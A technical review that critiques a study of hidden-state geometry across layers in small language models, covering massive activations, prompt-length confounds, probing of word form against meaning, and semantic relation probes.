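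In many models, one token's vector is much longer than the others, so an average over the tokens does not represent the prompt fairly. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few numbers in the hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. These *massive activations* occur in the same few coordinates whatever the input. They occur at the first token and, in some models, at punctuation marks or words such as *and*. They appear in an early layer, stay almost constant through the middle of the network and fade near the end.

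The exact values of massive activations carry almost no information about the prompt. When Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their averages from other texts did not change accuracy.

A token with massive activations usually becomes an *attention sink*, a token that later tokens attend to heavily regardless of its meaning. But the two can occur separately. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), changing how a model rescales its vectors can suppress the massive activations and leave the sink in place. The massive activations cause the distortion of the average.

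*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measured the length of the first token's whole vector in six models with up to 8 billion parameters. The length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically somewhere in layers 0 to 5. The other tokens' vectors grew closer to it in length only over roughly the last 15% of layers, where the ratio of the first token's length to theirs fell from more than 1,000 to less than 10. In a given model, the jump came at the same layer whatever the input, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M.

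At least two of the three models that Pandey and colleagues use have massive activations. Sun and colleagues list GPT-2 among the models in which only the first token has them. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations arise in the second layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, even when the input is five random tokens with no start marker. Neither study covers TinyLlama, the third model.

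An example with invented numbers shows what this does to a pooled path. Suppose that, in the middle layers, the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the same direction in every prompt, while every other token's vector has length 10. Within each of two prompts, these shorter vectors all point the same way, at right angles to the first token's vector and to the shorter vectors in the other prompt. From one layer to the next, the first token's vector grows by 10, or 1%, and the shorter vectors each move by 2 in a new, unrelated direction.

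| Illustrative values | 5 tokens | 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First token's contribution to the average | 200 | 67 |
| Contribution of all other tokens together | 8 | 9.3 |
| Cosine similarity of two prompts with unrelated content | 0.998 | 0.981 |
| Distance between them after rescaling to length 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Average turning angle in the middle layers | 52° | 83° |

The two prompts would have a cosine similarity of 0 and a distance of 1.41 at either length if the first token were excluded. Including it makes them look almost identical, so stability would be close to 1 even for prompts that have nothing in common. The distances would grow again when the first token stops dominating, at a depth that depends on the model, not the prompt. A researcher could mistake this growth for two senses separating at a consistent depth.

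One-word prompts are the extreme case. If *cat* and *sedan* are single tokens and no start marker precedes them, each is the first token of its own prompt. With the same invented lengths (1,000 for the shared part and 10 for the part that differs), their cosine similarity is 0.9999 and their distance is 0.014. The convergence index could not exceed 0.014 in those layers, however well the model distinguished animals from vehicles.

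Turning angles are affected differently because each step is the difference between two vectors, so any part that stays constant cancels out. But even a 1% change in a vector of length 1,000 is as large as the whole vector of an ordinary token. In the example, the large vector grows steadily along one line, which straightens the path, and this growth has three times as much weight in the shorter prompt. Prompt length alone therefore makes the longer prompt bend more, which is the pattern that Pandey and colleagues predict for reasoning. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations keep a stable direction once they have formed, so this kind of growth is plausible. The rate used here is only an assumption.

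When the massive activations appear, the pooled vector jumps by about 200 in the 5-token prompt and 67 in the 15-token one. This would give shorter prompts longer paths, contrary to the prediction for multi-step questions.

In LLaMA2-7B, the first token and the first full stop both carry massive activations. In Mistral-7B, according to *House of Cards* (2024), the first full stop carries them instead of the first token. The multi-step question about dolphins contains full stops and the king and queen analogy doesn't, so in such models the two prompts would differ in their massive activations even if they were equally long.

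Pandey and colleagues also run their prompts through an untrained model, but this control cannot separate the effects of massive activations from those of reasoning. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed Pythia models through training and found that massive activations emerged only after about 1,000 steps. An untrained network would therefore lack both the learned processing and the distortion. More direct checks are to leave the first token out of the average, rescale every token's vector to length 1 before averaging, and compare only prompts of equal length. For one-word prompts, a researcher can add the same start marker to each and exclude it from the average.

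### Paths across tokens and other uses of geometry

Several studies also measure curvature, but along the path connecting the states of successive tokens within one layer, rather than across layers. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Hosseini and Fedorenko in which this curvature was close to chance in early layers and lowest in the middle ones, particularly for predictable text. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) similarly found the straightest token paths in layers 15 to 25 of Gemma-2-27B, using 600 passages, and the effect was weaker for random text.

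The path across tokens within a layer can bend independently of each token's path across layers, so these results do not support the idea that harder prompts bend the layer path more. Suppose that every token's layer path is the staircase from (0,0) to (2,1), and that each token starts one unit to the right of the one before. The tokens then lie on a straight line at every layer, while each layer path turns by 90 degrees at every step.

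In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) represent a written argument as a series of points, one per reasoning step. Each point is the average of the final-layer states of the tokens in that step, with all the earlier steps as context. They used GPT-5 to generate 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps and to express them across 20 topics and four languages. They measure bending by *Menger curvature*, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three points. This curvature halves when all the coordinates double, while a turning angle stays the same.

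In Qwen3 0.6B, the position of the points mostly reflected language. The average cosine similarity was 0.85 for texts in the same language and 0.26 for texts with the same logic. The pattern of curvature from step to step reflected logic instead. Its average correlation was 0.53 for texts with the same logic, 0.11 for texts on the same topic and 0.13 for texts in the same language. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the order of the sentences, the correlation for the same logic fell to 0.02.

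This is evidence that a path's shape can carry information that the positions of its points obscure. It does not show that harder reasoning bends a path more, because Zhou and colleagues compared where paths bend, not how much they bend on average. Texts with the same logic also tend to have the same kinds of sentences in the same order, which could explain some of the match. Zhou and colleagues also did not relate the geometry to whether a model answers correctly. They cite work from 2024 that used features of embedding paths to detect inputs unlike a model's training data, a use that does not depend on what the curvature means.

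Probes that use straight-line distance assume that a model's representations follow Euclidean geometry. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* compares these probes with ones that measure distance in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from a point, so a branching tree fits with little distortion. On logic questions, the hyperbolic probes performed well at every layer. The Euclidean probes became much less accurate at the final layer of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning, but not in a standard Qwen2.5 model. A drop in a Euclidean measure can therefore reflect a change in how a model arranges information rather than a loss of it. At DeepSeek-R1's final layer, probes also recovered the hierarchy far better from words that mark reasoning than from an average over all tokens.

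## Geometry without labels: the 150-prompt study

Pandey and colleagues tested these predictions using only lengths, angles and distances. They trained no probes, arguing that a probe finds only the property a researcher has chosen in advance, while the shape of a layer path might reveal something unexpected. Most of their results compare one group of prompts with another, so these results still depend on groups the researchers chose.

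### Design

The three models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters, 12 layers), TinyLlama-1.1B (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers). Each of the five prompt families has 30 prompts. The category family consists of ten animals, ten vehicles and ten emotions, such as *grief* and *rage*. The ambiguous-word family has 15 words, each in two contexts. Another 15 pairs use unambiguous words for comparison.

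Pandey and colleagues compare two families with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all 60 values together and checks whether one family tends to rank higher. The test does not require the values to follow a bell curve. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the families did not really differ.

Running many tests produces some low p-values by chance, so they also apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The correction sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05 × k/m. The k smallest p-values count as significant, which limits the expected share of false positives among them to 5%.

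The preprint's second version is dated 10 June 2026. Its appendix lists 23 of the 150 prompts, and Pandey and colleagues refer readers to a GitHub repository for the rest. On 17 June, the preprint's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and papers, had no comments or linked datasets.

### Reported results

| Measure | GPT-2 Small | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak convergence index | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
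| Peak convergence index with random labels | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mean turning angle (radians), multi-step questions | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Mean turning angle, analogies | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Mean turning angle, ambiguous words | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mean turning angle, words from one category | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Mean turning angle, rewordings | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Growth in distance between two senses | 5.6 times | 4.9 times | 5.1 times |
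| Relative depth where that growth starts | 22% | 23% | 21% |

Pandey and colleagues conclude from these results and from the similarity between adjacent layers that words from one category converge in the middle and late layers, that harder tasks bend the layer path more, and that the two senses of an ambiguous word separate from about a fifth of the way through the network. They also conclude that processing has three phases, which they call encoding, elaboration and output preparation.

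Pandey and colleagues give three different ranges for analogies. The angles in the table are from their appendix and run from 0.58 to 0.65 radians, but their main text gives 0.54 to 0.61. Their abstract gives 0.71 to 0.83 for analogies and multi-step questions together, which is the range for multi-step questions alone. The abstract on their Hugging Face page leaves analogies out of this comparison.

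Pandey and colleagues expected rewordings such as *cat* and *the cat* to become more alike with depth, but they don't report the stability values that would test this.

### The four controls

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it can rule out | Findings with a reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Shuffle which words count as animals, vehicles or emotions | Any grouping of the words would produce a gap | Convergence |
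| Untrained weights | Run the prompts through the same architecture with random weights | The architecture produces the pattern without training | Turning angles, phases |
| Shuffled layers | Put the layers of each path in random order | The order of the layers makes no difference | Convergence, sense separation |
| Other projections | Redraw the figures with three methods of flattening vectors into two dimensions | One drawing method created the visible pattern | Phases |

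According to the abstract, all four effects vanish when the layers are shuffled and also when the weights are untrained. But Pandey and colleagues do not report both controls for any single finding.

The random labels are the most informative control. With them, the convergence index falls almost to zero, so the gap depends on the real categories. The gap could still come from other differences between animals, vehicles and emotions, such as word frequency or the number of tokens per word.

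With untrained weights, the differences in turning angle between families shrink to less than 0.05 radians, so the differences in the trained models depend on training. But massive activations also depend on training and can make prompt length affect the angle, so prompt length could still explain some of the differences.

Shuffling the layers tests very little. Suppose the distance between two senses is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three layers. Reordering the values as 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 removes the steady rise but leaves the values, including the peak of 0.6, unchanged. Shuffling would disrupt any rising sequence, whatever caused the rise.

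Pandey and colleagues compute their numerical results from the full vectors, so the choice of projection affects only the figures, which appear to show scattered prompts gathering into compact clusters. They fit each projection to the embeddings at layer 0 and reuse it for every later layer. This keeps the axes fixed, but it shows mainly the directions in which the prompts differ at layer 0. If later layers separate the prompts in new directions, much of that separation will not appear in the figures.

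None of the four controls removes the differences in length, template and vocabulary between the families. A multi-step question is still longer than a rewording when both are fed to an untrained model. A better control would keep the question's form but remove the inference. For example, *All mammals breathe air. Tables are heavy. Therefore dolphins* has as many words and full stops as the original question about dolphins, but its two statements can't be combined to reach a conclusion. If the turning angle reflects combining facts, it should be smaller for this version.

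### Turning angles and prompt length

In the printed examples, rewordings are one to four words long, sentences with ambiguous words five or six, analogies eight, and multi-step questions nine to 16. The average turning angle rises in the same order in all three models, so length could explain much of what Pandey and colleagues attribute to complexity. They describe all the prompts as 5 to 15 tokens long, but their examples include *Cat*, a single word, and a question comparing A with C by way of B, which has at least 18 tokens (16 words and two full stops).

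Single words are the exception, with paths that turn 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as those of rewordings, even though rewordings are usually longer. This is evidence against a pure length effect, but it doesn't fit the complexity account either, because there is no obvious reason why *cat* should need more computation than *a large gray cat*. *Cat* also appears as an example in both families.

The results also don't show that analogies bend the path more than ordinary sentences do. Analogies bend it only 0.03 to 0.04 radians (about 2 degrees) more than sentences such as *I walked along the river bank*. Given the reported spread and 30 prompts per family, that difference is 1.2 to 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Pandey and colleagues don't test this difference, because they compare each family only with the rewordings.

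The reported effect sizes also don't match the reported averages. They are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, computed on ranks. In GPT-2, multi-step questions average 0.78 radians with a standard deviation of 0.11, and rewordings average 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the distributions are roughly bell-shaped, practically every question would rank above every rewording, so the rewordings would take ranks 1 to 30 and the questions ranks 31 to 60. The mean ranks would then differ by 30, with a standard deviation of about 8.8 in each group, so d would be about 3.4, but the reported value is 2.31.

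Length has confounded measurements of other kinds of paths. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) followed hidden states from token to token at a fixed layer while models solved 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. They measured *directness*, the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the path length. Paths were less direct for harder problems, but the solutions to those problems were also longer.

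A random walk becomes less direct as it gets longer, even if nothing else about it changes. After n steps of equal length, it is typically about √n steps from its start, so its directness is about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400. When Gjølbye and colleagues removed the part of directness that length could predict, the relationship between difficulty and directness reversed in all three subjects, so that harder problems had more direct paths.

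Every layer path in a given model has the same number of steps, so this effect doesn't carry over directly. Prompt length instead affects a layer path through mean pooling. A statistical correction for length would work poorly because the printed rewordings and multi-step questions don't overlap in length. Separating length from complexity would require new prompts of equal length.

The families also differ in punctuation, since multi-step questions contain sentence endings and the printed rewordings and analogies don't. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, a model's hidden-state paths were straighter at the ends of sentences, and the difficulty of processing the words did not fully explain the effect.

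An average angle may also discard too much information. Gjølbye and colleagues cite Damirchi and colleagues (2026), who found that the full steps between layers predicted valid reasoning better than summary numbers did.

### Convergence within categories

The peak convergence index ranges from 0.38 for vehicles in GPT-2 to 0.61 for animals in TinyLlama. Pandey and colleagues rescale every vector to length 1 for this measure, so no two vectors can be more than 2 apart. They interpret the rising index as convergence towards *attractors*, states that a system returns to from nearby starting points. But they don't report the distances within and between categories separately, so the index may have risen without any category tightening. To test for an attractor, a researcher could disturb a hidden state in an early layer and check whether later layers bring it back.

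Pandey and colleagues also leave unclear what each category is compared with. They define the outside group as all representations outside the category, which could mean the 20 other single words or the 140 other prompts. If it means all 140, part of the gap between animals and everything else would come from the difference between single words and whole sentences.

For GPT-2, the index for animals peaks at 0.43 at layer 9, which is surprisingly high. If most of the prompts are single tokens, like *cat*, massive activations should keep the index close to zero through most of the network. Either the prompts contained more text, or the massive activations had less effect than other studies of GPT-2 suggest.

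### Separation of word senses

In GPT-2, the reported distance between the two contexts of an ambiguous word grows from 0.11 at layer 0 to 0.67 at the last layer. These distances give a ratio of about 6.1, but the reported ratio is 5.6. Rounding does not explain the difference, because it allows only ratios between about 5.8 and 6.4. Averaging 15 separate ratios could give a different result from dividing the average distances, but Pandey and colleagues do not describe doing this.

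The figure caption for this result gives a third ratio, 6.5, from distances of 0.103 and 0.666, and attributes it to "mock data". Pandey and colleagues do not explain the phrase, so it is uncertain whether the plotted curves are measurements, including the curve for unambiguous words, which stays flat at about 0.09.

The starting depth is inconsistent too. In the text, the distance in GPT-2 rises steadily from about layer 5, a relative depth of 42%, but in the summary table the rise starts at 22%, between layers 2 and 3. Pandey and colleagues give no rule for identifying the start. They cite a rank correlation of 0.81 as evidence that the depth is consistent across models. A rank correlation over three untied items can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so they must have correlated something other than the three models alone, and they don't name it.

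A larger problem is that their descriptions don't make clear whether they compared the states of *bank* itself or averages over each whole prompt. Neither choice easily explains the distances they report at layer 0.

If they used the state of *bank*, its two starting vectors would be identical in TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, because these models add no position information to the embedding. The starting distance would be zero, so the growth factor would be undefined.

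If the study averaged the word embeddings in each sentence, the distance at layer 0 should be larger than 0.11. *I walked along the river bank* and *I deposited money at the bank* share three of their six words. If every word's embedding had length 1 and was at right angles to the others, the two averages would have a cosine similarity of 3/6, or 0.5, and a distance of 1 after being scaled to length 1. Real embeddings are more similar to each other, which would reduce the distance. But 0.11 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.994, which is very high for two sentences that differ in half their words.

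The flat curve for unambiguous words also differs from measurements in other work. Scott and colleagues measured a late-layer shift for the same word in reordered sentences, with a median cosine distance of 0.19. That equals 0.62 on the scale used here, almost as large as the 0.67 reported for two different senses. The models and sentences differ, but a distance of 0.09 between unambiguous words in different contexts would still be remarkably small.

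### Three phases

Pandey and colleagues define their three phases by depth. The first ends a quarter of the way through the layers and the second ends three quarters of the way through, both rounded down to a whole layer. This puts the boundaries at layers 3 and 9 in GPT-2, 5 and 16 in TinyLlama, and 7 and 21 in Qwen2.5. The boundaries fall at the same relative depth in all three models because they are defined that way. Finding each model's boundaries from its own similarity curve and then comparing them would test whether the models actually agree.

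Pandey and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between adjacent layers in GPT-2 is 0.35 to 0.55 in the first phase, 0.70 to 0.85 in the second, and 0.60 to 0.70 in the third. In the untrained model, it stays above 0.92 throughout.

The other findings don't fit these phases well. Pandey and colleagues measured where a convergence index peaked for three categories in each of three models, and seven of the nine peaks fall in the last phase. Yet they place semantic convergence in the middle phase and recommend that phase for interventions on meaning. The largest turns come at layers 2 to 5 in GPT-2, 5 to 10 in TinyLlama and 5 to 9 in Qwen2.5, ranges that cross the first phase boundary in every model.

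These similarities are also hard to reconcile with the turning angles. Imagine watching a layer path from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. A straight path can cross at most 180 degrees of the view, however long it is, and each turn can add at most its own angle:

sum of angles between adjacent states ≤ 180° + sum of turning angles

GPT-2 has 12 steps and 11 turns. Across the five families, its turning angles average 0.56 radians (32 degrees), which allows a total of about 530 degrees. The midpoints of the three similarity ranges imply more than 570 degrees. For rewordings alone, the limit is about 375 degrees, but even the highest similarities in each range imply about 500. Both sets of numbers could be correct only if rewordings had much higher similarities than the other families, and if similarities either were mostly near the top of their ranges or varied widely between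 prompts.

Other researchers have also found three phases, but with different boundaries. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) reports them in thirteen models from six development teams. Early layers reshape the embeddings, middle layers each change the vector very little, and late layers move it back towards the region of the embeddings. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers like the smaller Qwen model, the analysis groups the first three layers with the last three. This suggests that the first and last phases are each much shorter than a quarter of the network.

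The same study attributes the stability of the middle layers to the growing length of the vectors. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to one of length 10 gives an adjacent-layer similarity of 0.89, while adding it to one of length 100 gives 0.999. Layers that add equally large vectors can therefore produce very different similarities.

This makes it hard to tell from similarity how much a layer contributes. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies layers with similarities above 0.95 as idle because they appear to add little new information, but Pandey and colleagues locate most of the semantic computation in the phase where similarity is highest. Similarity alone is not enough to choose between these readings, but researchers could test them by removing a layer and measuring how the output changes.

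Fixed fractions of depth may also be the wrong way to divide a model. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the directions of the vectors that layers add in several models and found that the pattern varies between models. In Qwen3-14B-Base, these vectors are strongly aligned in early layers, less aligned in middle layers and moderately aligned in later ones, but Qwen3-4B-Base does not follow this pattern. The study therefore treats the middle stage as a kind of processing that can occur at different depths.

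### Limits the authors acknowledge

Pandey and colleagues call the three-phase structure universal in their abstract, but later acknowledge that testing three decoder-only models of at most 1.5 billion parameters cannot support strong claims of universality. They think the phases may occur at different layers in models with 70 billion parameters or more, and in other architectures such as BERT. They also describe their prompts as linguistically narrow, with no multilingual, specialist or long texts, and note that pooling hides what happens to individual tokens.

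The most important limitation, according to the study, is that all its findings are observational. They show that geometry varies with the kind of prompt, but not that it affects what a model does. For example, the study suggests that changing how a model interprets an ambiguous word may work better before the two senses separate. Testing this would require activation patching, which the study leaves to future work.

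## Labelled comparisons and trained classifiers: word form against meaning

Distances alone cannot show whether two prompts differ in wording or in meaning. To separate the two, researchers first label which sentences mean the same thing or which verbs are in the past tense. They then compare distances between the labelled groups, or train a probe to predict the labels from hidden states.

### Training a probe and checking what it learned

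A probe learns from the hidden states of many words at one layer, which form the rows of a matrix X. A second matrix, Y, has a row for each state and a column for each possible label, with a 1 under the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Li and Subramani fit their linear probes by ridge regression, which finds the weights in one calculation:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the method penalises large weights. Multiplying a new state by W gives a score for each label, and the probe predicts the label with the highest score. The researcher then tests the probe on examples it was not trained on. The language model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

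Memorisation can account for much of a probe's accuracy. GPT-2 Small's states have 768 numbers each, which is enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labels, even random ones, on up to 768 states. If *walked* appears in both the training and the test sentences, the probe can learn to label that word *past* without learning anything about tense in general.

The random-label test that Li and Subramani use against this is a *control task*, which they take from Hewitt and Liang (2019). Each word form keeps the same random label wherever it appears, and the probe's *selectivity* is:

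selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

For example, suppose a probe must tell singular from plural nouns, and 80% of the nouns in the test sentences also appeared in training. A probe that only memorises gets all of those right and guesses half of the rest correctly, so it scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% on the random labels. If it scores 95% on the real labels, its selectivity is only 5 points. If it again gets every familiar noun right, it gets only 75% of the new ones right. A simpler probe that memorises poorly might score 90% on the real labels and 55% on the random ones. Its accuracy is lower, but its selectivity of 35 points is much better evidence that the states encode number.

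Selectivity is harder to interpret when the probed property is the word's identity. To give *walked* its random label, a probe has to recognise *walked*, so high accuracy on the control task is a sign that the state identifies the word. Low selectivity then means only that the probe gains little from *walk* and *walked* sharing a dictionary form.

### Word identity and inflection by depth

Li and Subramani tested 19 models on English and fewer on Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. In English, linear probes recovered a word's dictionary form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the early layers. Accuracy fell with depth, most steeply in BERT-like models and least in decoders with more than five billion parameters. In Turkish, it dropped from 95% to 25%.

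Probes identified inflection, such as tense or number, with 90% to 100% accuracy at nearly every depth in English and 80% to 90% accuracy in Turkish. Selectivity was 40 to 60 points for inflection and close to zero for dictionary forms.

Li and Subramani acknowledge that some of this contrast may come from differences in task difficulty rather than from the models. A probe for dictionary forms has to choose among far more labels than a probe for tense, and rare words account for many of the errors.

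Li and Subramani also trained a small neural network on the same states, because it can separate labels that a linear probe cannot. They describe word identity as increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers, which would mean the information is still there but in a form that linear probes miss. The evidence for this is weak, because the neural network was only slightly more accurate than the linear probe at most depths. It also had lower selectivity, so they attribute some of its extra accuracy to memorisation.

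Probes trained only on the output of the attention blocks recovered a word's dictionary form with 20% to 40% accuracy in the middle layers, compared with 60% to 90% for the residual stream. This fits the idea that the residual stream carries the word's identity forward from earlier layers. Li and Subramani also probed OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B at several training checkpoints. Inflection was highly readable from the earliest checkpoints, but accuracy for dictionary forms tended to decline as training continued, so the loss of word identity is at least partly learned.

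### Sentences that share words but not meaning

A word can stay recognisable in its hidden state without having much effect on how close whole sentences are. To measure that effect, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used triplets of an anchor, a paraphrase and a distractor. One example is:

- Anchor: *A motorcycle is parked inside of a building*
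- Paraphrase: *The building contains the parked motorcycle*
- Distractor: *A motorcycle is parked outside of a building*

They rescale each sentence's vector to length 1 and measure the straight-line distance d between vectors at the same layer. A triplet counts as a success if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

d(anchor, paraphrase) < min[d(anchor, distractor), d(paraphrase, distractor)]

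A layer's *triplet success rate* is the share of triplets that meet this condition. If the three distances were in random order, the rate would be one third, so a lower rate means that shared words systematically outweigh shared meaning.

Rizwan and colleagues drew triplets from CounterFact, a set of prompts about facts, and SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions. They used 125,000 triplets from 5,000 CounterFact items. The distractor in each concerns the same kind of fact about a different person, as in *Justin Fleming was originally from* and *Andrew Durante is originally from*. In the 4,752 SugarCrepe++ items, the distractor changes an object, an attribute or a relation. The team tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each in a version trained only to predict text and a version further trained to follow instructions. They also tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which are trained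 to place texts with similar meanings close together.

Shared words caused failures at every depth. The later layers of Llama and Gemma separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, but still had many failures on the captions. Averages over all tokens generally did better than the last token's state, especially on CounterFact. The instruction-trained versions closely matched the others up to about the middle of the network and then improved faster, which suggests instruction training mainly changes the later layers.

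The two embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where detecting a different name is enough. On the captions, they did best when the main object changed and poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed, as with *open* and *closed* pizza boxes. Training for similarity of meaning therefore reduced the influence of shared words but did not remove it.

This weakness affects tools that compare texts by their hidden states. Rizwan and colleagues tested BERTScore, which rates summaries this way, on 500 documents. For each document, they had a language model write a text that reused its words but was about something else. BERTScore rated this text at least as highly as the real summary in 64% of cases.

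### A dip in the middle layers

Rizwan and colleagues found that word identification and performance on tasks that depend on meaning both got worse in the middle of the network. If models replaced form with meaning as depth increased, performance on those tasks should have improved as words became harder to identify.

For word form, they trained a probe at each layer to identify the token at each position in passages from Wikipedia. The probe transforms the hidden state and picks the token whose input embedding is closest in direction to the result. Token identity was easy to recover in the earliest layers and hardest around mid-depth. It became partly recoverable again in later layers, then less so near the output.

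The late recovery may depend on how this probe works. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* reports that late layers move the vectors back towards the region of the embeddings, which would help a probe that compares states with embeddings. Li and Subramani used a different kind of probe and describe a decline in later layers without such a recovery. Some of this probe's accuracy could also come from memorisation. In Llama 3.2 3B, whose states have 3,072 numbers, the probe has about 9.4 million weights and typically learns them from about 150,000 tokens, and Rizwan and colleagues report no control task for it.

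To measure meaning, they used MTEB, a public collection of tests for text embeddings. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity rose from the early layers, fell or stalled in the middle and rose again near the top. Reranking scores stayed almost flat, and clustering scores rose unevenly with depth. The best layer was usually one of the last few, but not always the last.

The dip in both form and meaning occurred at about 40% to 60% of a model's depth. Averaging over tokens could explain part of it. In the motorcycle example, the anchor and distractor have eight words each and the paraphrase has six. If massive activations make the first token dominate the average in the middle layers, a difference in length can push the paraphrase away from the anchor. Consistent with this, the triplet success rate for the last token usually levelled off or rose slowly over the same layers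 instead of dipping. But averaging can't explain the whole dip, because probes on individual tokens also did worse there, for both token identity and word senses.

The dip appears to conflict with an influential account of the middle layers. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Skean and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that models compress a prompt in the middle layers and expand it again later, and that the compressed layers have the strongest representations. The measure of compression is *prompt entropy*. It treats the variation among a prompt's token vectors as a set of independent directions, where μᵢ is the share of the total squared length along direction i:

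H = −Σ μᵢ log μᵢ

Low entropy means a few directions account for nearly all the variation. Rizwan and colleagues found the same fall and rise in entropy, but their meaning scores were weak around the lowest point and improved only after entropy had begun to rise.

The two studies agree that quality does not rise steadily with depth and that the last layer is often not the best. They could also agree on where the best layers are if Skean and colleagues' strongest intermediate layers lie beyond the dip, at perhaps 70% of the depth. They would still conflict over the lowest-entropy layers, which cannot be both the best and among the worst for the same model and task. Differences in models and tasks could explain this conflict.

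Entropy may also be a poor measure of how much a model has condensed a prompt's meaning. Two token vectors of equal length at right angles give an entropy of 0.69. Making one 100 times longer lowers the entropy to 0.001, though neither changes direction. A very long first-token vector can therefore produce very low entropy regardless of the other tokens. Rizwan and colleagues also found a dip in the KaLM embedding model, where entropy stayed roughly constant, so the dip doesn't seem to require compression. Recomputing entropy without the first token, for the same models and tasks in both studies, would help settle the question.

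### Relations between words

Synonyms and antonyms offer another way to test form against meaning. *Happy* and *sad* appear in similar contexts, so a model could give them similar vectors despite their opposite meanings. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, took 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as *The word A relates to B*, and averaged the hidden states over each sentence. They then trained a linear probe to predict the relation, with no word appearing in both training and test pairs. Because the five labels were equally common, guessing would give 20% accuracy.

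| Relation | Example | Pythia-70M, average of all layers | GPT-2, average of all layers | Llama 3.1 8B, average of all layers | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | *happy*, *sad* | 65% | 68% | 91% | 98% |
| More specific word (hyponym) | *dog*, *beagle* | 55% | 59% | 80% | 84% |
| More general word (hypernym) | *dog*, *animal* | 50% | 52% | 66% | 75% |
| Synonym | *happy*, *joyful* | 46% | 50% | 72% | 74% |
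| Unrelated | *dog*, *table* | 49% | 62% | 86% | 93% |

Diera and Scherp conclude that antonyms are the easiest relation and synonyms the hardest in all three models. This order holds for Pythia and GPT-2, but in Llama hypernyms have the lowest average, and the best-layer figures for hypernyms and synonyms are nearly equal. Spelling may also help with antonyms, because many English pairs, such as *able* and *unable*, differ only by a prefix.

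They also conclude that the signal is strongest in the middle layers, partly because the *centre of mass*, the average layer number weighted by accuracy, was close to half the depth for every relation and model. But this measure would be exactly 0.5 of the depth for a probe that was equally accurate at every layer, and only 0.52 for one whose accuracy rose steadily from 60% to 80%. The best layer was only 2 to 9 points more accurate than the average, and its position was uncertain. These results fit a signal spread across most of the network at least as well as one centred in the middle.

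The same study shows that unlabelled comparisons of vectors can miss distinctions that a trained probe detects. When Diera and Scherp fed in words without the sentences, the average cosine similarities for synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words became nearly identical after the embedding layer. The probe could still tell antonyms from other pairs, but its input had both words in one sentence. Part of the high similarity may come from anisotropy or a dominant first token, which a linear probe can learn to ignore.

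Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, set a harder test and got much weaker results. They took nouns from a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word, and paired words from different sentences, so the model never read the two together. Their probe covers six relations and a class of unrelated pairs. It scores each relation r with its own matrix:

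score(r) = wᵀWᵣv

Here w and v are the states of the two words. The probe predicts the relation with the highest score. As a control, they trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted its result, which removes any success that comes from learning how common each relation is.

They report F1, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found, and runs from 0 to 1. After subtracting the control, no model exceeded 0.27 on any of the six relations. LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 0.25 for hypernyms, 0.15 for antonyms and 0.10 for synonyms, but 0.46 for unrelated pairs. Fasttext, an older model that gives each word a single fixed vector, scored slightly higher than LLaMA for antonyms, at 0.16.

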